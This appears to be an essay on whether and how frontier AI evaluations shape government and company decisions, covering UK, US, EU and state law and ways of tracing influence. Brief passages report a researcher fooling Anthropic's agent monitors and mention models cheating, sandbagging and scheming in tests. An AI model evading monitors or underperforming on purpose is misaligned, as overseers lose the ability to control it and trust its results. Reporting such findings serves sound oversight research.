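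This is an unusually direct link between a dangerous-capability test and a regulator that can compel companies to act. The letter only sets out an expectation, but its recipients know that Ofcom can follow it with an order. However, Ofcom's power extends only to the operators' networks, so it can make them harder to attack but cannot make OpenAI or Anthropic change a model.

On 15 May 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a similar warning. They said that frontier models' cyber skills could exceed those of a skilled practitioner, at greater speed and scale and sometimes at lower cost. AISI had published results of this kind, but teiss' *Chaos or control* does not attribute the statement to those results. The authorities could have reached that view from the developers' own reports.

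AISI's results have also accompanied a decision to use the models. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, has been trying out frontier models for defending government systems. Its case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, cites AISI's evaluations as evidence that the models are improving. A team like this has the authority to choose its tools and a direct interest in choosing well. Scores that one office uses to assess the threat from attackers can also help such a team decide which model to try.

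### The Prime Minister

AISI briefed the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that he asked it to publish. It also shared the Zero Energy findings with him before they became public. On 30 November he quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. AISI believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

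The letter was an expert judgement based on more than tests. AISI can measure the length of tasks a model can complete, but whether oversight will keep up depends on future research and developers' choices, among other things. Ministers may find such a judgement more useful than a score because it is closer to what they have to decide, but it is also harder to check.

Burnham announced that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" that would, among other things, let independent experts check how developers manage the risks. AISI will publish proposals for international standards. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* states that he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations,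 but he did not order them to do anything.

Several other measures in the same announcement have different origins. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, months before Mythos Preview became public. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions prompted two reviews, one of whether the bill should cover government services and one of every department's defences. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services, but the announcement does not connect that money to a particular result.

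Burnham therefore gave AISI's work as a reason for only two decisions, the committee and the G20 plan. AISI was not his only source even for these, since he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. On the day Burnham gave evidence, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety. The two men had just talked, but WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* does not suggest that Burnham had asked for the delay.

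Burnham hopes to secure the compact at the summit Britain will host in November 2027, but he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. If AISI's faster estimate of progress holds, models will by then be able to complete tasks about eight times as long as they can now.

### The United States

AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Like AISI, it relies on voluntary agreements with developers, and its parent body, NIST, is not a regulator. OpenAI made the repairs to ChatGPT Agent voluntarily.

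CAISI also tests models whose developers have made no agreement with it. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber skills. The result might help an official decide which models a government department may use, or how urgently to prepare for attacks. But it cannot lead to a recall, because nobody can take back a model's weights once others have downloaded them.

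The Office of the National Cyber Director's reported request in September apparently changed what two companies did, although the office cited neither a law nor a test result. An American official who was worried by a test result might be able to delay a release in the same informal way. Outsiders would find this hard to prove, since neither the request nor the result would have to become public.

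Claude Fable 5 was suspended for roughly 18 days after its launch in June 2026. The suspension would be stronger evidence of official power over a model only if a government office caused it, and it would count as a decision based on an evaluation only if that office also acted on a test result. The suspension's timing and length do not establish either point.

President Trump has more authority than any of these offices, and in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His statement does not rule out action after an alarming result, but it does not specify what kind of result would lead him to act. The White House accord that companies signed that month is voluntary, and the federal FRONTIER Act is a bill that has not become law.

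### The European Commission

The European Union has gone further and required evaluations by law. Its AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking its defences, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

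These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can start by asking a developer for documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert. The developer must give access to the model, which may include its source code.

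If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses access or disobeys can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission is therefore a potential decision-maker, with the right to see a model and the authority to act on the result. The Act allows the Commission to intervene but does not oblige it to, and developers do not need its approval before releasing a model. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. A test result will have led to an official decision under the Act only when the Commission has evaluated a model and required a change because of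 what it found.

The EU has also delayed parts of the Act. The delay to December 2027 that teiss describes applies to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, but does not suspend the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, assesses its models against them and applies safeguards. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

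The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. This partly fills a gap that Barnes described in 2024, when METR had no power to hold companies to their promises. The law does not require an outside audit or specify what a developer must do after a bad result, but a developer that wrote a clear condition for pausing into its framework would have a legal duty to pause when a model met that condition.

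The law binds a developer only to its own framework, which the developer may rewrite if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its general promise to hold back. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with the revenue from a major model. In the invented example, a developer that bears only 30 of the 100 in harm will hold back a flagged model only if it stands to lose a further 5.9 by releasing it. A fine of this size would rarely make up that difference, although the publicity from a lawsuit might.

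New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it could not have forced a developer to change a release in 2026. The bill the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with rules close to California's. Developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

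California had also considered stronger rules in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required annual outside audits and forbidden developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators in both states were willing to bar a release after some bad test results, but the governors were not.

### Apollo's two regulatory assumptions

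In 2023 Apollo Research assumed that regulations would require both external, independent audits and action after concerning results. The last two columns of the table show how closely the laws match each assumption.

| Place | Must the developer test? | Must it publish results? | Must an outsider audit it? | Must anyone act on a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No; testing is voluntary | No | No | No |
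| European Union | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No; the AI Office can demand them | Not routinely; the Commission may appoint experts | The developer must reduce the risk, and the Commission may demand more |
| California | Yes, as its own framework describes | Yes, in summary | No | Only as its own framework promises |
| New York, from 2027 | Yes, as its own framework describes | Yes, in summary | No | Only as its own framework promises |

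None of the four requires the regular, independent audit that Apollo had in mind. The EU comes closest, with a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Companies that sign agree to use outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Developers still choose their evaluators, and Apollo warned that they would tend to choose cheap ones.

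The second assumption has held up better. In the EU, a developer that finds a systemic risk has a legal duty to reduce it, and the Commission can remove the model from the market. But the law sets no capability level at which the Commission must do so. Officials will have to decide what counts as a serious and substantiated concern, much as Shevlane and colleagues left someone to decide when a result was "sufficiently concerning".

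## What "informing policy" means and how to test the claim

Few laws require anyone to act on a test result, so evaluators usually claim only that their work informs policy. That could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence: that a minister changed a decision because of a test, that the test made her think AI is more urgent, or that her press office mentioned it to a journalist.

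### Three kinds of use

Social scientists who study how people use research commonly distinguish three kinds of use, defined in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001). Use is instrumental if a study leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, conceptual if it gives people new ideas about an issue without changing their decisions, and symbolic if people use it to justify views they already hold.

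OpenAI used CAISI's findings instrumentally when it repaired the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that CAISI had reported.

METR's November 2026 assessment of research at Anthropic had a conceptual use. According to Mowshowitz, it led many readers to expect very powerful AI sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at METR, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR estimated about two times. Because Greenblatt gave his figure in advance, outsiders can see how far METR's estimate was from it. Officials seldom record their beliefs this precisely, so it is hard to show that a report changed their minds.

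A British government statement from September 2026 looks more like symbolic use. Researchers at Anthropic had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and the Financial Times had reported that the company had withheld its latest model from AISI. In reply, a Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* said that Britain had the world's best-funded AI security institute, that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, and that policy decisions would be "grounded in the evidence". The spokesperson cited the test without saying what it had found or which decision depended on it.

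The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) comes close to listing symbolic use as a benefit. It says that AISI's findings give the public "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development", a benefit the government can claim whatever the tests find.

Carol Weiss, an American scholar of research and public policy, drew finer distinctions in a 1979 article that AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. One of her seven models, the problem-solving model, resembles instrumental use. Officials have a question and researchers answer it. For this to work, particular officials must be responsible for a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, arrive while those officials are deciding, and not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss thought it "wildly optimistic" to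 expect this routinely. The decisions that studies did directly affect were usually minor and narrow. The record of AI evaluations looks similar so far, since developers have repaired filters much more readily than they have postponed launches.

Weiss believed that most social research influences policy through "enlightenment", as its concepts gradually spread among informed people and change how they see a problem. Conaway, in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, quotes an earlier article in which Weiss wrote that officials use research less to find solutions than to orient themselves to problems. If Weiss was right, an evaluator who cannot name a decision their work influenced may still have had a large effect. But Weiss also warned that false ideas can spread this way, that sensational findings can crowd out important ones, and that advocates of almost any policy can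 find some research to support it.

Symbolic use can also have real consequences. Suppose a legislator who has long wanted compulsory testing cites an AISI result to win over a colleague. The result may change the colleague's vote even though it didn't change the legislator's mind. Weiss noted that research is more likely to make a difference when it reaches people who are already willing to fight for it.

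### A ladder of evidence

Evidence that a report influenced a decision ranges from proof that somebody sent it to proof that the decision would otherwise have been different.

| Rung | What could show it | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | The evaluator's own records | Apollo Research's comment to NIST | Whether anyone read it |
| Read | Notes of a meeting, or detailed questions from the recipient | An official asks AISI how it ran a test | Whether it affected what the reader thought |
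| Cited | A reference in an official document | Ofcom's letter to network operators links to AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview | Whether the document would have said the same without it |
| Given as the reason | A minute, letter or speech explaining the decision | Andy Burnham cites AISI's advice in explaining his new cabinet committee on AI | Whether it was the real reason |
| Changed the outcome | A record of what the decision would otherwise have been | OpenAI repairs flaws it learned about from CAISI | How much harm the change prevented |

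Landry and colleagues used a similar scale with six stages, adapted from one that Knott and Wildavsky published in 1980. It runs from sending results to practitioners, through efforts to adopt them, to influence on decisions and finally practical application. Landry and colleagues analysed survey data from 1,129 Canadian social scientists to see what helped researchers move from each stage to the next. The main barrier was at the first stage, where many researchers never sent their results to practitioners. METR, Apollo and AISI publish and brief officials regularly, so any difficulty they have is more likely to come at a later stage.

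The survey asked researchers about the influence of their own work. Researchers know whether they sent a report, but they often have to guess whether it affected someone else's choice. Evaluators who describe their own impact have the same problem. For the top two rungs, the best evidence comes from the recipient, although a minister may also overstate how much the science influenced her when that suits her.

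Landry and colleagues treat the stages as cumulative, but influence can skip a stage. An official might act on a conversation with an evaluator and never cite the written report. AISI keeps some results secret, so the public record might not show that a decision depended on one of them. A missing citation is therefore weaker evidence against influence when the work is confidential.

### Tracing one decision

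Suppose a nonprofit evaluator tests how quickly AI models can exploit newly announced software flaws. It hopes a ministry will shorten its 14-day deadline for government departments to install security updates. The evaluator sends its report in March, and in June the ministry cuts the deadline to three days. This example and its numbers are invented.

Outcome mapping would have started before the test. Canada's International Development Research Centre developed the method for planning and assessing aid projects. A project has to name its "boundary partners", the people it deals with directly and can hope to influence, and describe how their behaviour should change. Here, these would be the team that sets the ministry's security standards. "The government" would be too vague, and the technicians who install the updates would not qualify because the evaluator never deals with them.

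Project staff then set progress markers, ranging from changes they expect to see to changes they would love to see. The evaluator might expect the standards team to attend a briefing, would like the team to ask for data on the software that departments actually use, and would love the team to propose a shorter limit. With these markers, the evaluator could discover in April that the team had never opened the report, while there was still time to respond. But if the team proposed a shorter limit, the markers alone would not show that the report caused the change.

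Contribution analysis deals with causes. Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, sets out six steps:

1. Set out the question about cause. Did the report contribute to the three-day limit?
2. Write down the theory of change and what could go wrong with it. The team might read the report, conclude that 14 days was too long and persuade its minister, or it might already have had a shorter limit in mind.
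3. Gather the existing evidence.
4. Assemble the story of how the report contributed, and look for its weak points.
5. Seek more evidence on those points.
6. Revise the story.

Mayne also asks whether a project of that size could plausibly make the expected contribution. A short report could well prompt a review of one time limit, but it is much less likely to account for an entire national computer security strategy.

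An investigator must take other explanations seriously. The ministry may have acted because an attack in April shut down a government payment system, or because an allied country had just introduced a three-day limit. If the ministry had already budgeted for faster updates in January, most of the evaluator's account would no longer hold. TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing* quotes Befani and Mayne's rule that it is reasonable to call a project a contributory cause if evidence confirms the steps in its theory and the investigator has accounted for other major influences. According to BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, the result is a plausible conclusion with a stated level of confidence rather than a measurement of the effect.

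A report can contribute to a decision without changing the outcome. If the April attack would have been enough to produce the three-day limit, the ministry would have adopted it without the report, even if officials relied on both. The evaluator could truthfully say that it had contributed, but it could not claim the top rung of the ladder or count the benefits of the new limit as the value of its test.

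Process tracing examines the chain of events in more detail. Befani and Mayne (2014), in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, contrast methods that measure the size of a net effect with methods that explain how the effect came about. The second kind suits a one-off decision, because there is no identical ministry without the report to use as a comparison. The investigator works out what traces the report would have left if it had influenced the decision, and how likely each trace would be if it had not.

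Bayes' rule combines these judgements. Let p be the probability, before looking at the evidence, that the report mattered, meaning that the ministry would have decided differently without it. Let a be the chance of finding a particular piece of evidence if the report mattered, and b the chance of finding it if the report did not. After finding the evidence, the probability that the report mattered is

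P = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The investigator starts at 30 per cent. She then looks for a citation in the ministry's announcement, or for an internal minute that gives the report as the reason for the new limit. Each row below starts again from 30 per cent.

| What she finds | Chance of this if the report mattered | Chance if it did not | Probability that the report mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The announcement cites the report | 80% | 50% | 41% |
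| The announcement does not cite it | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| A minute gives it as the reason | 30% | 2% | 87% |
| No such minute | 70% | 98% | 23% |

A citation adds little support for the claim because ministries often cite reports that changed nothing. The minute is much stronger evidence because officials would rarely write it if the report had played no part. Failing to find such a minute is only weak evidence against the claim, since even influential reports seldom leave such a clear record. Process tracers call evidence like the minute a "smoking gun" and a check like the citation a "hoop test". A true claim should usually pass a hoop test, so failing it counts against the claim more than passing it counts in favour. In this example, a missing citation halves the probability that the claim is true.

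These results depend on invented probabilities, of which the 2 per cent is the least certain. If officials often use a respectable report to justify a decision they have already made, that figure might be 10 per cent, and the minute would raise the probability only to 56 per cent. A February draft that kept the limit at 14 days would help to rule this out, because it would show that officials had not settled on three days before the report arrived. The April attack could still be the reason they changed the limit.

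How the evaluator found the citation also matters. Suppose the report influenced nobody, but the ministry publishes 20 documents that year, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of mentioning it. The chance that at least one mentions it is then 64 per cent. An evaluator who searches all 20 and reports only the citation has much weaker evidence than one who chose a single document in advance and found the citation there.

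### Who uses METR's time-horizon chart

METR's best-known result is a March 2025 chart of the length of software tasks that leading AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR reported that the time horizon of leading models had been doubling about every seven months.

The essay *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) asks whose decisions the chart informs. Its author had built one of the tasks in METR's test suite and had become less proud of that work. The essay names several prominent users of the chart. Kevin Roose profiled METR in the New York Times and reported that both enthusiasts and worriers had used the chart to support their case. Rogé Karma drew on it in an Atlantic article about whether AI was a financial bubble. Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the investment firm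 Sequoia wrote in January 2026 that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks. They extrapolated METR's trend and projected that agents could reliably do a day of expert work by 2028 and a year of it by 2034.

The journalists cited the chart, and Sequoia gave it as a reason for optimism about AI, but the essay names no investment that Sequoia made because of it. Its author thinks the chart probably increased funding, since investors tend to follow one another. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, also suspects that it influenced significant investment. Both authors draw on remarks by the same OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon" and once wrote that stock markets depended on the chart, so the second account is not really separate evidence. A bank or fund could supply better evidence by publishing a forecast before and after a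 new METR result.

If the essay is right about investors, the chart has a decision-maker, though not the one METR wanted. Investors might well allocate their money differently if the curve flattened. The essay argues that they and the AI companies gain from automation while everyone else bears much of the risk, so information that mainly helps investors could make the public worse off. It concludes, with some doubt, that the chart increases the danger overall. Even a report that reaches the top rung of the ladder may therefore have changed the outcome for the worse.

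The essay also compares the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular rate. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that it had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies invested enough to keep up with it. According to the essay, METR's trend line now plays the same role for AI.

One forum reply to *Measuring is not enough anymore* disputes this, arguing that the chart came out after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and so cannot have influenced that model or any earlier one. It also argues that capabilities grow predictably with computing power, data and model size, regardless of what anyone wants. The dates are correct, but the chart could still have influenced later models. The second argument doesn't settle the matter either, because scaling laws describe what companies get for the money they spend on computing power, and the essay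 is about how much money investors give them.

The reply also cites the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, who extrapolated the time horizons to estimate when AI would automate coding. This is stronger evidence of use than a newspaper citation, since the data went into a calculation that anyone can repeat with different numbers. The reply adds that METR has used the measure in its own judgements. After testing GPT-5.1, for example, METR reached a conclusion that a developer could act on. It extrapolated the trend six months ahead and concluded that, if the trend held, further development would pose low risk from the threats METR had considered.

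The chart's influence on safety researchers is mostly conceptual. The essay's author reports from experience that it shapes researchers' intuitions and helps them plan future work. shash42 thinks they rely on it far too much and change their forecasts and research priorities because of it. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, even by accident. METR has published its own notes on the chart's limitations. According to METR's *Progress Report December* (2026), by February the best models could do almost all the tasks even in the expanded set.

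The evidence about governments is thinner. METR's *AI action plan comment*, a submission to the US government, mentions its forthcoming research, and that mention puts the chart on the lowest rung. The essay suggests that governments are "effectively informed" by such evidence, but its only example is an article by an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox's explainer for policymakers, suggests that officials with time to follow only one indicator should follow this chart, but it doesn't show that any of them did. None of these works identifies an official document or a government decision that relied on the chart.

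Burnham's warning to MPs in November shows little about METR's influence. He told them that AI systems that build better AI systems had "come a lot closer in recent months", a possibility METR studies. But the Associated Press report on the hearing does not mention METR. It attributes his evidence to AISI, which makes its own measurements of how quickly AI is advancing.

### Six claims of impact

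The claims below come from five documents: METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025); Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions*; AISI's post looking back on its first year, written when it was called the AI Safety Institute; AISI's factsheet; and *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025). The table records what each document says about who acted, the decision, the date and the evidence.

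| Claim | Who | What decision | When | What evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR: its work "will feed directly into company risk management and government risk tracking" | Companies and governments, unnamed | None given | In future | None |
| METR: AISI "has already used the dataset" to test monitoring systems | AISI | How to test monitors | By November 2025 | AISI could confirm it |
| Apollo Research: it "met and engaged with various senior decision-makers" | People at named bodies, including the EU AI Office | None given | Over six months | None beyond the statement |
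| AI Safety Institute: tests give governments a basis "to decide if, when and how to intervene" | Governments, unnamed | Whether to intervene | Not stated | No example |
| AI Security Institute: its report "will be used to inform policy decisions" | Not stated | None given | In future | None |
| Beaumont: AISI worked with developers to "drive concrete mitigations" | OpenAI and Anthropic, for biological safeguards | Mitigations, not described | During 2025 | Dozens of vulnerabilities found; OpenAI has described some repairs |

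METR's claim about the dataset is the easiest to check because it has a named user and purpose. AISI used METR's examples of behaviour that undermines evaluations, such as models cheating or deliberately doing badly, to test how reliably different monitors detect it. This is instrumental use by another evaluator. It is also the least impressive of the claims, because no government policy or AI model changed.

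Beaumont's claim is the strongest of the six because the developers could fix the vulnerabilities and OpenAI has independently said that it fixed some. A list of fixes would have been more useful than the number of vulnerabilities. Beaumont also reports that AISI ran exercises and briefings across government to help officials plan for new AI capabilities. An exercise can change how officials respond in a crisis, and AISI could show this by recording officials' plans before and after the exercise, without publishing the secret parts.

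Apollo's meetings with officials show only that it reached them. The effect of its work on standards would be easier to trace. Apollo Research's *Our work advancing scientific understanding to foster an effective international evaluation ecosystem* calls standards "an effective lever" for steering national and international rules. Apollo took part in the yearly revision of a University of California, Berkeley guide to managing the risks of general-purpose AI. If Apollo published its suggestions, anyone could compare them with the editions before and after, but they would still need to check whether other contributors had asked for the same changes.

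Evaluators often cite publicity as a sign of success. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) lists 13 news outlets under recent major coverage and calls one of its papers "well-received". In that paper's experiment, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The coverage shows that the result reached many people, and an employer might have reconsidered a purchase because of it, but the list does not identify any employer that did.

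METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says that "at least one government unit" uses METR's software for running evaluations, but does not name the unit. It also describes a finding with an obvious decision-maker, Anthropic. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company testing the software that watches its AI agents for severe misbehaviour, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been watching the researcher's notes. Anthropic could have repaired the monitors or widened what they watched. The report does not say whether Anthropic did either, though METR could have asked and added the answer in one sentence.

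Apollo has proposed a related check, in which governments would compare evaluation results with records of the harm that the same systems cause after release, and stop using evaluations or evaluators that prove ineffective. This would show whether a test predicts harm, but a government would also need to record its decisions to show whether anyone acted on the result.

The sentence in AISI's factsheet is the easiest to improve, because the government controls both the report and the offices that might use it. A version that someone could check might read:

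> In June 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre will use AISI's estimate of how fast AI cyber skills are improving to review its advice on security updates. If the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling in less than six months, it will recommend a shorter deadline for installing updates. Otherwise it will leave the deadline unchanged. It will publish its decision and reasons by 31 July.

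The centre never made this promise, and the six-month figure is invented. When the factsheet appeared in December 2025, AISI's estimate of the doubling time for some cyber tasks was about eight months, which would have left the deadline unchanged. The government later cited an estimate of four months. Had it been available for the June review, the rule would have required a shorter deadline, and by August anyone could have checked whether the centre had recommended one.

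## Why vague claims of influence last, and whether they do harm

A checkable promise like the invented one about the National Cyber Security Centre takes only a few sentences to write, yet most claims of influence name neither an office nor a decision. Some possible explanations have good evidence behind them, while others are guesses about people's motives.

### Possible reasons for vagueness

Some of the vagueness comes from secrecy. Apollo Research gives each new project its highest level of privacy by default, and staff must justify lowering it. Governments also forbid or discourage some staff who discuss AI policy from sharing their thinking online, according to a commenter on *Our current big stupid*, a forum essay about preparing for a time when many more people worry about AI.

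But an evaluator can often keep its advice secret and still say which office it briefed and before which decision. Apollo publicly addressed its comment to NIST, and Andy Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter to him. Confidentiality therefore explains missing details better than missing recipients.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose contributors include staff of METR and Apollo, says that developers usually grant access to private information through individually negotiated contracts and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An evaluator in this position has a reason not to announce that a company ignored its advice. The ControlAI adviser reports that unnamed insiders expected to lose access to models if they criticised AI companies in public. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*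 (2026) reports that after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

Evaluators' dependence on developers is well documented, and there is some testimony that they fear losing access. It is a conjecture that either makes their claims of influence vaguer. METR published an unfavourable review of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026 and received much wider access in October, so evaluators do not always lose access when they openly criticise a developer.

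Funding may matter too. Apollo launched in 2023 with an estimated $1.4 million gap in its first-year budget. Eighteen months later it was still seeking recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropic funders, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). A broad aim is safer in a grant application than a promise to change one decision, because that promise may visibly fail within a year. An evaluator might therefore prefer broad aims, but this doesn't show that funders reward them. A funder could find out by asking every applicant to name an expected decision and comparing the answers with what happened.

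Vague claims may also last because influence takes years to appear, as Carol Weiss thought it usually did. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes how regulations have incorporated forms of auditing that began as attempts to turn general principles into company practice. The people who developed those methods could hardly have named the laws in advance. Such a delay is a good excuse for not proving influence this year, but a weaker one for not saying what kind of law an evaluator expects to affect.

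Some missions are also so broad that almost any event would fit them. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that Apollo Research's governance team works on "translating technical AI safety concerns into policy and institutional responses". Apollo could say that the translation had worked if a government passed a law, or that more was needed if none did. In an earlier summary, Apollo said that the team "communicates our technical work to governments", which a single email could satisfy. The wording is clearly broad, but we can only guess whether anyone chose it to avoid failure. The 2026 update also makes a claim that anyone can check, which is that Apollo's Charlotte Stix led the chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

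### Theories written after the work

Some theories of impact may also be post hoc, meaning that someone wrote them to justify work they had already chosen. This could easily happen with evaluations, which are unusually easy to start compared with other AI research. Researchers also tend to choose projects that suit their skills. Apollo's first team had eight researchers and engineers with strong backgrounds in technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Such a team would more naturally test models than lobby legislators.

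The dates do not support calling Apollo's theory of impact post hoc. In its May 2023 launch post, Apollo already said it planned to help policymakers draft auditing regulations, and it published the detailed theory that November. The founders' private motives are harder to establish, and they may have had several.

A theory of impact devised after the work began can still be true. A scientist might start testing models because the work is interesting and later discover that it helps a company repair its safeguards. But someone who has already spent years on a project has a strong reason to find it valuable, so readers should ask for more evidence than the author's confidence.

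Evaluators also change their theories for good reasons. An honest revision includes the earlier theory and the evidence that changed the evaluator's mind. The work should usually change as well. If an organisation gives its tests a new purpose every year but keeps running the same tests, the purpose probably did not determine which tests it chose. Finally, it should be possible to show that the new theory is wrong. An evaluator might write, for example, that it will no longer test models shortly before release if, within two years, no developer has changed a release because of its results.

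Apollo's recent change of approach does well by these standards. In 2023, Apollo wrote that if its assumptions were wrong, auditing might not be a good use of talent and time, or its strategy would have to change significantly. One assumption was that developers had a safe environment for building a system before its audit. In September 2026, Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that tests of the final model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It added that severe risks can appear while a company is using a model internally, and that many of them depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Apollo then agreed to send a team into OpenAI.

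There are two reasons for caution. METR had made a similar argument in January 2025, so Apollo was not responding only to the summer's incidents. Apollo was also preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit from the conclusion. Still, Apollo named the old method's faults, and its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in actual decisions.

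METR's move away from developers' commitments is harder to judge. METR already aimed to prevent surprise before Anthropic dropped its general promise to hold back, and its work has changed along with its theory. But without a stated level of danger at which its warnings should lead to action, it is difficult to say what would count as failure.

### Results that change nothing

Vague claims of influence are a more serious fault if evaluations can do harm, as Anton Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. He argues that each time a company publishes a worrying result and releases the model anyway, people get more used to it, and later results will have less influence.

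Leicht presents evaluators with a dilemma. If their results mean current models are seriously dangerous, evaluators should be demanding that companies stop. If the results only show where the technology is heading, dramatic publicity about each new model is overblown and will give people a reason to discount a real alarm. Leicht believes the second interpretation is correct.

Leicht also thinks the incentives favour frightening results. Journalists report them, and developers can benefit because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. People then interpret the same result in opposite ways. If testers prompt a model to scheme and it does, those who already feared scheming see a dangerous ability, while sceptics see a model that did what it was told. He compares this to the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Legislators would struggle to agree on a threshold for such a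 result.

The invented test can show how even a careful official might learn to ignore warnings. Suppose the official thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the test works as described, in which case 47 per cent of flagged models are dangerous. The official also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it flags models at random, at the same rate, in which case only 10 per cent of flagged models are dangerous. Suppose also that every dangerous model soon causes visible harm. Developers then release several flagged models, and nothing bad happens.

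| Flagged models released without harm | Official's confidence that the test works | Chance that the next flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 36% |
| 3 | 45% | 27% |
| 5 | 22% | 18% |

An official with a cut-off of 20 per cent would have held back the first flagged model but would release the sixth. This reasoning is correct given its assumptions, but the assumption that danger always becomes apparent quickly is weak. A year without visible harm does not disprove a forecast about what models will do in two years. Leicht therefore wants each result labelled as being about either the current model or the direction of the technology.

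He also wants results to end in a clear recommendation, ranging from no release to unrestricted release. Someone other than the evaluators could write it. For example, a neutral body could combine several evaluators' findings and advise on the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly proposes that audit reports include recommendations, and that company boards and sometimes regulators receive the full reports.

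The strongest reply to Leicht is that people can ignore recommendations too. Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 was very clear, and it probably changed little. Evaluators might lose authority faster if their recommendations are repeatedly overridden than if their scores are repeatedly ignored. To make a recommendation, they also have to weigh the downsides of delay, which they may know little about. These are good reasons to let another body give the advice, as Leicht allows, but weaker reasons for nobody to give it, because a written recommendation at least lets outsiders compare the advice with the decision and with what happened later.

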